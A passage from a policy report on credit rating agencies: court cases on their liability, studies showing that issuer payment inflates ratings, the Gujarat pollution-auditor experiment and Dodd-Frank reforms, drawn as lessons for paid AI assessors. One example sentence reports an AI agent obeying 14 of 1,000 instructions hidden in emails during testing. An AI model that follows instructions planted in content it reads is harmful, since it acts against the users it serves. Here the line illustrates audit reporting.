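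In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2009), Judge Shira Scheindlin of the Southern District of New York let the investors' fraud claims proceed and dismissed their other claims. She accepted that the First Amendment usually protects ratings unless there is actual malice, but made an exception for ratings that go to "a select group of investors rather than to the public at large", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings*. She also held that a rating could be the basis of a claim if the agency did not genuinely and reasonably believe it, or if it had no basis in fact. According to PLANSPONSOR, a trade magazine for pension managers, she noted that the agencies were paid more than three times their normal fee, and only if they gave the desired ratings.

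Barclay Damon's *Rating the Raters* (2009) pointed out that she had ruled only on whether the complaint was sufficient. No jury decided whether the ratings were fraudulent. According to the investors' lawyers, Robbins Geller, the defendants settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial. Law360 reported that this suit and a second one settled for a combined $225 million. Robbins Geller also quotes a Reuters comment that investors in more than three dozen other cases against the agencies had failed to get past the preliminary stage.

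CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, bought $1.3 billion of notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. It sued the agencies for negligent misrepresentation, which did not require proof that they had lied. The agencies asked the court to strike out the claim under a California law against suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. The California Court of Appeal agreed in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014) that this law covered the ratings, but it let the suit go on because CalPERS had shown that it could probably win.

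Their main reason was that the agencies knew things investors couldn't find out. The contents of an SIV were secret, and even within Moody's they were shared only as needed. Former executives of Moody's and S&P testified that the agencies had also shaped the SIVs by setting requirements for their assets and capital. California law can treat a professional's opinion as a statement of fact when the professional has special knowledge and the listener reasonably relies on the opinion.

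The judges also rejected the idea that a rating only predicts the future. The agencies monitored each SIV for a continuing fee and usually confirmed its rating every year, so a AAA rating implied that the SIV was currently able to pay. CalPERS' expert, a former Moody's employee, found a basic flaw in that assessment. The agencies had foreseen that a market crisis might stop SIVs from selling new notes, but had assumed that the SIVs could then raise cash by selling their assets. She saw no basis for thinking that 28 SIVs could sell hundreds of billions of dollars of similar assets during the same crisis.

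An AI certificate can be a similar claim about the present. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers return each year to check that a company still meets the standard, so a customer can reasonably take a current certificate as a statement about the company now.

### Public ratings and private deals

| Case | Who received the rating | Who sued | Result for the agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Jefferson County* (1999) | Subscribers and news services | The rated school district | Won |
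| *Compuware* (2007) | The public | The rated company, which was also the client | Won |
| *Ohio Police & Fire* (2012) | Anyone, for 254 securities; qualified institutions, for 54 | Investors | Won |
| *LaSalle* (1996) | A select group of institutions | Investors | Fraud and negligence claims went ahead |
| *Abu Dhabi* (2009) | A select group of institutions | Investors | Fraud claims went ahead, then a settlement |
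| *CalPERS* (2014) | Qualified investors, and readers of the agencies' websites | An investor | Negligence claim went ahead, then settlements |

An agency is safest from liability when it publishes a rating to the world, because the rating then looks like financial journalism. It is most exposed when it supplies a rating for a private deal with a few chosen buyers, because that looks like a service to particular customers. Those buyers are also the kind of limited group that § 552 of the *Restatement* protects.

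Courts disagree about how many investors count as "a few". US law restricted the SIV notes to wealthy investors and large institutions. In *CalPERS* the judges treated those investors as a narrow enough class, especially because the product was obscure and the agencies had helped to create it. The Ohio funds made much the same argument about their 54 private securities, but the Sixth Circuit said the thousands of qualified institutions in the United States were too many to count as a limited group.

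A rating can be posted online without being purely public. The agencies had put the SIV ratings on their websites and sent them to Bloomberg and Reuters, as they did with ordinary bond ratings, but CalPERS' claim survived because the ratings also appeared in the documents used to sell the notes.

Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Yale, complained to the radio reporter Bob Moon that under this distinction "institutional investor fat cats" could sue over private deals while ordinary investors, who cannot take part in them, could not. Institutions are also better able to check a rating for themselves, so the investors who depend most on ratings have the least legal protection.

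The best defence of the distinction is that the threat of lawsuits could silence public criticism. A 1990 law review article quoted by the Tenth Circuit argued that investors should rely on the market and competition, not juries, to keep agencies careful. This argument is persuasive for harsh ratings. Jefferson County was a borrower trying to punish an agency for an unwelcome view, and a developer could do the same to an AI assessor that publishes a damaging result. The argument is much less persuasive for favourable ratings bought by the borrower, because the market failed to keep the agencies careful about mortgage securities.

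### Australian courts and S&P's disclaimers

Australian judges had no First Amendment to apply when they considered a wrong AAA rating. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created the Rembrandt notes, a complicated product that used heavy leverage to bet on the credit of large companies and increased its bets after losses. S&P rated them AAA. Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which sold investments to councils in New South Wales, bought some of the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils. Within two years the councils had lost more than 90% of the money they had invested.

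In *Bathurst Regional Council v. Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot found that S&P had been negligent and that its AAA rating was misleading and deceptive. She found that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating. S&P had accepted the bank's estimate of market volatility instead of calculating its own, and the real figure was nearly twice as high.

S&P pointed to its disclaimers, which said that a rating was an opinion and not a recommendation to buy, and that investors should assess the investment themselves. Jagot accepted that a rating was an opinion, but found that it was an expert's opinion about creditworthiness, given for investors to rely on, and that it implied S&P had reasonable grounds and had taken reasonable care. Telling investors that a rating isn't advice to buy does not tell them that the agency may have skipped the analysis.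 The councils could not have checked the notes themselves, so the advice to do so was of little use.

S&P also raised Cardozo's concern about indeterminate liability. The judge rejected this argument because S&P knew what kind of investor would buy the notes and the size of the issue limited the possible loss. She divided responsibility for the councils' losses equally among S&P, ABN AMRO and LGFS. A full bench of the Federal Court dismissed the appeals in 2014.

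The decision shows that a disclaimer of reliance can fail when a document's purpose is to be relied on. British courts might reach a different result, as the bank's defeat in *Barclays v. Grant Thornton* suggests. But that case concerned an auditor's report, which is written for shareholders, while a rating is meant for investors. An AI certificate used mainly to persuade customers looks more like a rating.

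### Puffery, and what the agencies paid

In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion under a 1989 law against frauds that affect federally insured banks. It alleged that S&P had knowingly inflated ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs between 2004 and 2007 to please the banks that paid its fees, while promising the public that its ratings were objective and independent. The usual defence that a rating is only an opinion was of little help, because the department claimed that S&P did not believe its own ratings.

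S&P responded that its promises of independence were "puffery", the legal term for boasts so vague that no reasonable person would rely on them, such as "the best coffee in town". A federal appeal court had accepted the same argument in 2012, in a lawsuit that shareholders brought against S&P's parent company. But in July 2013 Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the government's case. He reasoned that S&P had published specific rules about what its analysts must and must not do, and that those were not boasts. He also asked what value S&P's ratings could have added if no investor believed they were objective.

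If S&P had won that argument, it would have undermined its own product, because readers learn nothing from a rater's claim to be independent if the claim is puffery. AI assessors also often describe themselves as independent on their websites. A buyer can tell such a claim from puffery if it comes with rules whose violation could be detected, such as a ban on analysts discussing fees with clients.

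S&P also claimed that the government was retaliating against it for lowering the rating of US government debt in 2011. It withdrew that allegation when it settled in February 2015.

| Agency and year | Who received the money | Amount | What the agency admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitch, 2011 | CalPERS | Nothing | Nothing |
| Moody's and S&P, with Morgan Stanley, 2013 | Investors in *Abu Dhabi* and a related suit | $225 million | Nothing publicly |
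| S&P, 2015 | Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia | $1.375 billion | Facts, but no breach of the law |
| S&P, 2015 | CalPERS | $125 million | Nothing |
| Moody's, 2016 | CalPERS | $130 million | Nothing |
| Moody's, 2017 | Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia | Almost $864 million | Facts, but no liability |

The facts the agencies admitted in their settlements are more informative than the amounts they paid. S&P acknowledged that it had considered the effect on its business with the banks when deciding how to test and introduce updates to its CDO model. Moody's acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some of its top ratings than the one it had published, and had not told the general public.

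According to the Justice Department, S&P's $1.375 billion settlement exceeded its profit from rating mortgage securities and CDOs between 2002 and 2007. Under the honesty condition, it was probably still a weak deterrent. A penalty about as large as the gain deters only a firm that is almost certain to pay it, and S&P paid at least eight years after earning most of the money. S&P gained less from leniency than its whole profit, since honest ratings would also have earned some fees, but it was also less than certain to pay. Without an unusually determined government, S&P might have paid only the investors who had bought in private deals.

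### When an honest opinion misleads

The Supreme Court again considered statements of opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). When Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, sold shares, it told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it for taking kickbacks from drug companies. Investors sued Omnicare under a law that makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in the document that registers its shares for sale.

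Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, explained that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion can still be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the sentence contains a false fact. Her example was a company that says it believes its televisions have the highest resolution on the market because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If the competitors have the technology, the sentence contains a false fact even if the company believes it.

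An opinion can also mislead by leaving something out. Investors who read "We believe our conduct is lawful" expect the company to have made some serious inquiry. If it never consulted a lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite view, the sentence could mislead them even if the belief was sincere. But Kagan wrote that a speaker need not disclose every fact that points the other way, because readers know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence. Readers must also take account of any hedges and disclaimers, and investors who sue must identify the particular facts that the company left out.

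*Omnicare* interpreted one securities statute, so it does not govern an ordinary negligence claim against an assessor. But its reasoning fits the agencies' conduct well, because an investor who saw an Aaa rating from Moody's would expect Moody's to have applied its published standard. In its *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2015), a pension fund that had sued S&P's parent company cited *Omnicare* and alleged that S&P had advertised public, non-negotiable criteria while applying secret ones.

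### Sorting the sentences in an AI evaluation

There is no single answer to whether an AI evaluation is "an opinion", because one page can contain measurements, judgements and forecasts. These example sentences could all come from the report on the customer-service agent that the software company sold to a bank.

| Sentence | Kind | What could show it to be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The agent obeyed 14 of 1,000 instructions hidden in emails." | Measured fact | The test records |
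| "We ran every test in the agreed plan." | Fact about the work | The test records |
| "In our opinion, the agent's defences are strong." | Judgement | Proof that the assessor didn't believe it or hadn't done the work it implies |
| "The agent is unlikely to leak customer data in the next year." | Forecast | A leak alone wouldn't; proof of disbelief might |

Adding "in our opinion" to either of the first two sentences would make no difference under *Milkovich*. Most disputes would arise over the third. In the earlier example, the assessor's staff had skipped most of the planned tests, but a reader would assume the judgement rested on all of them. A court that followed the reasoning in *Omnicare* or *Bathurst* could find the judgement misleading even if the staff sincerely thought the defences were strong.

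"Strong" is also vague in the way that "negative outlook" was. An assessor could avoid some liability by replacing its numbers with adjectives, but its report would be less useful. This is a drawback of the opinion defence, which gives the most protection to the sentences that tell readers least. The rule about disclosed facts, by contrast, encourages assessors to tell readers more. If an assessor publishes its test results next to its judgement, readers can see how it reached that judgement, and American courts are more likely to protect the judgement, provided that the results are accurate and complete.

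The defence also depends on how the assessor distributes its report. METR posts its reports for anyone to read, and whether a powerful AI model is dangerous is a matter of public concern. A developer that sued METR over a harsh but honest judgement would probably lose, as Jefferson County did. A company that relied on a mistakenly favourable judgement would probably lose too. METR's readers also have no contract with it to sue under.

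Suppose instead that the software company pays an assessor for a report and shows it confidentially to five banks that are considering the agent. This resembles *LaSalle* because the company hired the assessor, the readers are few and identifiable, and the assessor may have joined calls to reassure them. If the assessor also advised the company on how to fix the agent so that it would pass, the case looks even more like *CalPERS*. The banks would still have to overcome the disclaimer of reliance and any release letters they had signed, but the assessor could not count on a First Amendment defence.

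A restricted-use clause, like those in SOC 2 reports, therefore has a drawback for the assessor. It excludes claims from everyone except the named readers, but it also helps those readers show that they belong to a limited group and that the report was a private service to them. An assessor that wanted the full free-speech defence would have to publish the report, which its client may not want competitors and attackers to read.

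Many vendors have both a public badge and a confidential report. Certification to a standard such as AIUC-1 implies that the assessor found the standard's specific controls in place, even though the badge shows little more than that the product passed, which sounds like an opinion. If a required control was missing on the day of the assessment, a buyer could prove that with the vendor's own records, without having to show that anyone's forecast was wrong.

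## Whether payment by the rated company biases the rating

In their settlements, S&P and Moody's admitted to specific commercial decisions about particular products, but those admissions don't show how much payment by issuers changes ratings in general. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the rating an agency would have given the same bond if someone else had paid. Economists have used substitutes, such as the rating from an agency with different customers, the output of the agency's own model, or the rate at which the bonds later defaulted.

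### The same borrower rated twice

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

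S&P became more generous only where it had a commercial reason, on bonds likely to bring higher fees and on bonds of weaker companies, which gain more from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this increase lowered the yield, the annual return investors demand, by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

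This evidence comes from one switch at one agency half a century ago, and S&P may have changed its methods for other reasons at about the same time. A coincidence is less likely because the increase was concentrated in the bonds where S&P's conflict of interest was greatest. But rating levels alone cannot show which agency was right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, because it knew less. Issuers can share private information with an agency they have hired, and Lee et al. (2021) note that such agencies argue this access makes their ratings accurate.

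Baghai and Becker (2018) could test that argument in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* because they had data on defaults. A 2010 change in Indian regulation required rating agencies, including the local subsidiaries of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, to disclose what each issuer paid them for other services, such as consulting on risk management. Because many Indian companies had ratings from several agencies, Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that the same company received in the same year from an agency that sold it other services and from an agency that did not.

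The agency with the extra business rated the company 0.3 notches higher on average, a notch being one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. The gap grew with the amount paid and was especially large near thresholds such as BBB−, the lowest investment grade. These clients defaulted within a year more often than other companies with the same grade, and the default rate rose with the amount they had paid. If the agencies had simply known their clients better, the clients would have defaulted no more often than the other companies.

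Some of the causation could run the other way, since a company may give its consulting work to whichever agency already rates it favorably. Readers of the rating would be misled in either case. Baghai and Becker think their estimate is probably too low, partly because agencies may have behaved better once they had to disclose the payments. They also cite an American study that found no relation between the fee and the rating, though its sample was too small to rule one out.

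One of these extra services is a rating assessment, in which the agency tells a company what grade it would get if it went ahead with, say, a merger. Fitch introduced this service in 2002. The year before, its chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, said that Fitch had considered offering it and seen the danger. After an agency has guaranteed a AAA, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards".

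### Ratings above the model's answer

The errors on CDOs were far larger than a fraction of a notch. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) assembled data that one leading agency used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share the agency's model allowed at AAA with the share the agency rated AAA.

In a 2009 draft of the study, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of the differences between the AAA slice the model allowed and the one the agency approved were upward. On average, the agency added 12.1% of the CDO's value to the AAA slice, and it added most where the model allowed least. For the fifth of CDOs with the lowest scores, the model allowed 42.6% at AAA and the agency raised this to 69.4%. For the fifth with the highest scores, the model already allowed 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. A bank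 could therefore assemble a much riskier pool and still sell more than two-thirds of it as AAA.

Griffin and Tang found that neither the skill of a CDO's manager nor insurance on the deal explained why analysts went above the model's figure, though an analyst might reasonably give credit for either because models leave things out. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, whereas adjustments based on real information should have made the ratings more accurate.

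The agency had also relaxed its own standard for default risk. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs completed before April 2007 met the standard the agency reported for AAA, and most of the rest met only its AA standard. Griffin and Tang calculated that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average, eight notches lower.

Issuers paid for all 916 ratings, so the study has no unpaid ratings for comparison, and over-optimism could explain some of the generosity. A companion paper by the same two economists points towards commercial pressure. They found that the agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged CDOs more accurately than the team that handled new business, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

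If agencies were protecting their income, they should have favoured their biggest customers. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similar, equally rated ones from small issuers, and the large issuers' securities later fell further in price. Investors evidently suspected that large issuers' AAA ratings were less reliable, and they were right, though the extra yield did not cover the later losses. The comparison is indirect, because large issuers may have differed in ways other than their bargaining power, such as the loans they bought.

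### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves BBB, and each agency is equally likely to rate it correctly, one notch too low, or one notch too high. The issuer asks several agencies for a provisional rating, then pays for and publishes only the highest.

| Agencies consulted | Chance that the published rating is too high | Average error in the published rating |
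| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | None |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 notches too high |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 notches too high |
| 10 | 98% | 0.98 notches too high |

With three agencies there are 27 equally likely combinations of errors. In 19 of them at least one agency is too generous, in seven the best rating is correct, and in one all three agencies are too harsh. The best rating is therefore too generous by an average of (19 − 1)/27, or two-thirds of a notch. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract this from the rating, but investors who see one rating usually cannot tell how many others the issuer turned down. The same problem arises when the developer in the earlier example commissions three reports and blocks the unwelcome ones.

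Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so this arithmetic doesn't explain why ratings became so inflated shortly before 2008. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) attribute the change to complexity. Agencies nearly agree about an ordinary company's bond, so shopping gains the issuer little, but they disagree much more about a complicated product. If the errors in the example were three notches instead of one, the best of three ratings would be two notches too high on average, enough to lift a BB bond out of junk. At some level of complexity, the improvement in the rating becomes worth the cost of consulting another agency.

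To shop for ratings, an issuer must also be able to suppress a rating it dislikes. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, point out that companies selling ordinary bonds in the United States mostly cannot. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued, taxable corporate bonds, using public accounts if the company refuses to pay. A bank selling a CDO can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the details of the deal.

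Researchers disagree about how much shopping occurred. If it was common, a CDO slice rated by only one agency should have been riskier, because the other agencies may have refused the grade the bank wanted. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that by January 2008 agencies were more likely to have downgraded slices with a single rating, particularly if that rating came from S&P. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Defaults are the better test, because a downgrade is the agency's own decision and January 2008 was early in the crisis.

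Griffin, Nickerson and Tang concluded that shopping was only part of the problem, and that agencies were also "catering", or adjusting their ratings to avoid losing business. Agencies adjusted their model's results upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Requiring issuers to publish every rating they obtained would remove the bias from shopping, but it would not stop two agencies from each lowering its standards to match the other. Investors had paid more for CDOs with two ratings, believing the second was an independent check.

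### Booms and trusting buyers

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that inflate ratings deliberately. An agency privately judges an asset to be good or bad, and the issuer pays only if it likes the result. If the agency calls a bad asset good and the asset fails, the agency loses future business. Some buyers take ratings at face value, while others work out the agency's incentives and discount its ratings. The model is the honesty condition from earlier in the report, with the gain and the chance of exposure spelled out.

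To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the fee is $1 million and an agency caught inflating a rating loses $5 million of future business. When the agency judges an asset bad, it is right 90% of the time. Bad assets fail 30% of the time, and good assets never fail. An inflated rating therefore has a 27% chance (0.9 × 0.3) of being exposed, which makes the expected loss $1.35 million. Because this is more than the fee, the agency stays honest.

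In a boom, fewer bad assets fail because weak borrowers can refinance or sell their houses at a profit. If only 10% fail, the expected loss drops to $450,000 and inflating the rating becomes profitable. When there are more trusting buyers, an issuer also earns more from an undeserved AAA and will pay more to get one. If the fee rises to $1.5 million, the agency inflates even when 30% of bad assets fail. The mid-2000s had both a boom and many trusting buyers, and He, Qian and Strahan found the large issuers' advantage in data from that boom.

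### Rivals paid by issuers and rivals paid by investors

More competition can worsen ratings if it reduces an agency's reputational capital, although many officials and investors thought before the crisis that it would improve them. In the example above, if a new rival took half of the agency's future business, exposure would cost the agency only $2.5 million. The expected loss in ordinary times would drop to $675,000, and the agency would inflate its ratings.

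Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch from a minor agency into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but its growth varied a lot between industries. They examined how the two older agencies' ratings changed in the industries where Fitch gained most.

Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose in those industries and became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

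Fitch did not enter industries at random, so some other feature of those industries might have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several possibilities. Fitch's share was not related to an industry's profitability or growth in borrowing. Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share, so those industries had not become harder to judge. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of corporate bond ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. And S&P's entry into the market for insurers' ratings, where it faced a single established agency, made ratings more informative, according to research that Becker and Milbourn cite. Harm from competition is therefore plausible, and theory predicts it, but it is not firmly established.

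The results are more encouraging when investors pay the competing agency. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, sells its ratings to investors and began covering different companies at different times. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. A likely reason is that investors could now compare the two agencies' ratings, so a slow or flattering S&P rating was more likely to be exposed.

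However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, and it may have chosen those that were starting to worry investors, which S&P might have been watching more closely anyway. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* also reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, so some of S&P's improvement may have come from better information rather than more honesty. A study of China, reported in *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2024), found a similar effect across a whole market. Nine issuer-paid agencies inflated their ratings less after a new agency, China Bond Rating, entered in 2010 with a partly investor-paid model.

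### Reputation and the record on corporate bonds

The agencies answer that concern for their reputation keeps them honest. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, described rating as a business "where reputational capital is more important", and S&P made the same claim to an equity analyst in 2007, the year the mass downgrades began. Becker and Milbourn, who quote both, also cite some evidence for the claim. Covitz and Harrison (2003) studied Moody's and S&P ratings from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was only beginning to grow, and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. By contrast, *Capital Market Consequences of Reputation Damage to CRAs* (2025) reports that the agencies' failure to predict defaults in time has dented their reputations "time and again".

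*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer-pays as "a stronger and less biased signal" than the alternatives. Its evidence includes ten-year default rates, which were lower for higher ratings even among mortgage securities and CDOs. This is a weak test because it checks only whether the ratings are in the right order. If 10% of AAA bonds and 40% of BBB bonds defaulted, the order would be right, but an investor who bought AAA bonds expecting a default rate under 1% would still have been badly misled.

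The defence is much stronger for ordinary corporate bonds. Jiang and colleagues measured a bias of a fifth of a category in those ratings, compared with eight notches in the CDOs that Griffin and Tang studied. Becker and Milbourn explain that companies have difficulty shopping for ratings, and anyone can check a rating against the company's public accounts. Complicated private products had neither protection, and a few large banks brought the agencies much of the business.

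The most recent comparison of payment models partly supports the agencies. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares corporate bond ratings from three agencies paid by issuers with those from Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Qin and Zhou concluded that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings. Their comparison might understate the effect of payment, though, because S&P was already competing with Egan-Jones, and if Xia is right, that competition improved S&P's ratings.

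Egan-Jones also changes and reverses its ratings more often than the large agencies do. Some investors want such quick changes. Nguyen and colleagues studied the shareholdings of mutual funds and other institutions from 1999 to 2017. These institutions sold shares around Egan-Jones's downgrades but did not respond to downgrades from the three large agencies, which suggests that they considered those downgrades old news. They bought shares after upgrades from the large agencies but did not respond to Egan-Jones's upgrades. If investors thought that agencies paid by issuers inflated all their ratings, they should have discounted those agencies' upgrades. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these agencies delay bad news but have no reason to delay good news.

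Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the result. Those who own a company's bonds or shares want a high rating, while those who have bet against the company want a low one. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely telling the commission that it did not know which of these positions its subscribers held. Staff had passed information about subscribers' positions to Sean Egan, the agency's founder and main analyst, at least three times.

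*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment by the accounting researchers Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li. Graduate business students acted as rating analysts and were told what position their agency's important client held in the company they were rating. They gave the same company a higher rating when the client would profit from good news and a lower one when the client would profit from bad news. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, since those investors would be more likely to notice it. The participants were students rather than professional analysts, but they showed this bias without any money changing hands.

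Financial rules also distort ratings that investors pay for. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A generous rating lets investors hold these bonds with less capital, so investors can want the regulatory licence Partnoy describes as much as issuers do.

Investor-paid ratings also have a commercial weakness, because investors who don't subscribe can often learn from the behaviour of those who do. In the model in Bongaerts (2019), *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, this free-riding is one of the reasons accurate investor-paid agencies do not take over the market. The payer would have to be someone without a stake in the rating, an arrangement economists have tried outside finance.

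### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured what it released into the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. To keep auditors honest, the court required them to get a new certificate every two years and limited them to three consecutive years at one plant. They could also lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors.

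Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 plants in two regions that had to have such audits. They left about half of the plants under the existing system, and for the other half they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
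- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 on average, which was often too little to cover the tests.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

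The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The engineers found that 59% did. The numbers the auditors invented varied little, and nearly three-quarters of their readings fell just below the limit.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
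| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Pollution about six months after the last audit | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the selection of better auditors does not explain the drop. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for large violations, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before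 the experiment.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from ending payment by the plant, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment of auditors to plants, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks together. They added only the accuracy bonus later, and they have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that it improved reporting further. The higher fee probably did not work simply by making auditors richer. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper testing cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

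They also argue that each part would have been weak alone. An auditor on a good flat fee with no back-checks could keep the fee and also take a side payment from the plant. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. With random assignment but no regulated fee, auditors might be paid too little to do the tests. The evidence from Gujarat therefore gives less support than it might seem to credit rating reforms that changed only one of these.

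The back-checks also depended on a second team being able to sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the readings. No comparable measurement exists for a rating agency's estimate of the chance that a mortgage security will default over thirty years. Even in Gujarat, auditors in the new system, who knew they might be back-checked, still reported particulate readings just below the limit more often than the engineers did.

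## What happened when lawmakers raised rating agencies' liability

In Gujarat, the reformers stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress let issuers keep choosing and paying their rating agencies, and tried instead to deter inaccurate ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, made the agencies easier to sue, put them under closer supervision and told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings. It left for further study a more radical proposal to have a public board assign agencies to issuers.

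### What the Act changed

Section 933 made it easier for investors to plead fraud against rating agencies. Before seeing any of the defendant's documents, an American investor who sues for securities fraud must usually set out detailed facts strongly suggesting that the defendant knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Under Section 933, an investor suing a rating agency can instead show a strong likelihood that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its own method relied on, or failed to have a competent source independent of the issuer verify them. Checking a sample would satisfy the verification requirement. The agencies' standard notice that they do not audit what issuers tell them could therefore help an investor's complaint.

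Section 933 also exposes rating agencies to the same penalties for their statements that accountants and securities analysts face. Companies that make forecasts can often avoid liability by attaching meaningful warnings, but the section denies that protection to ratings, so disclaimers on ratings lost some of their legal value.

Section 939G abolished the SEC's Rule 436(g), which since 1982 had exempted recognised rating agencies from the consent and liability rules for experts. A company that sells bonds to the public files a registration statement, and any expert it quotes there, such as an auditor, must consent in writing. If the quoted material is false or misleading in an important way, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the bonds sue the expert without proving fraud or carelessness, and usually without showing that they read the statement. The expert can escape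 liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for its view. As the law firm Chapman and Cutler explains, abolishing the exemption meant that an agency whose rating appeared in a registration statement would have to consent and accept an expert's liability.

This was the Act's most important change for disclaimers. The 1933 law voids any term in which buyers give up their rights under it, so an agency could not have used a disclaimer to avoid this liability. Calling the rating an opinion would not have been a complete defence either, under the Supreme Court's later reading of Section 11 in *Omnicare*.

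Section 939A targeted what Partnoy called the regulatory licence. It gave every federal agency a year to review its rules for references to credit ratings, and required it to replace them with another standard of creditworthiness. The SEC reported on its review in July 2011, but rewriting the rules took much longer. The rating requirement for money market funds, Partnoy's example, lasted until 2015, and the SEC did not remove ratings from its rules on trading during bond offerings until 2023.

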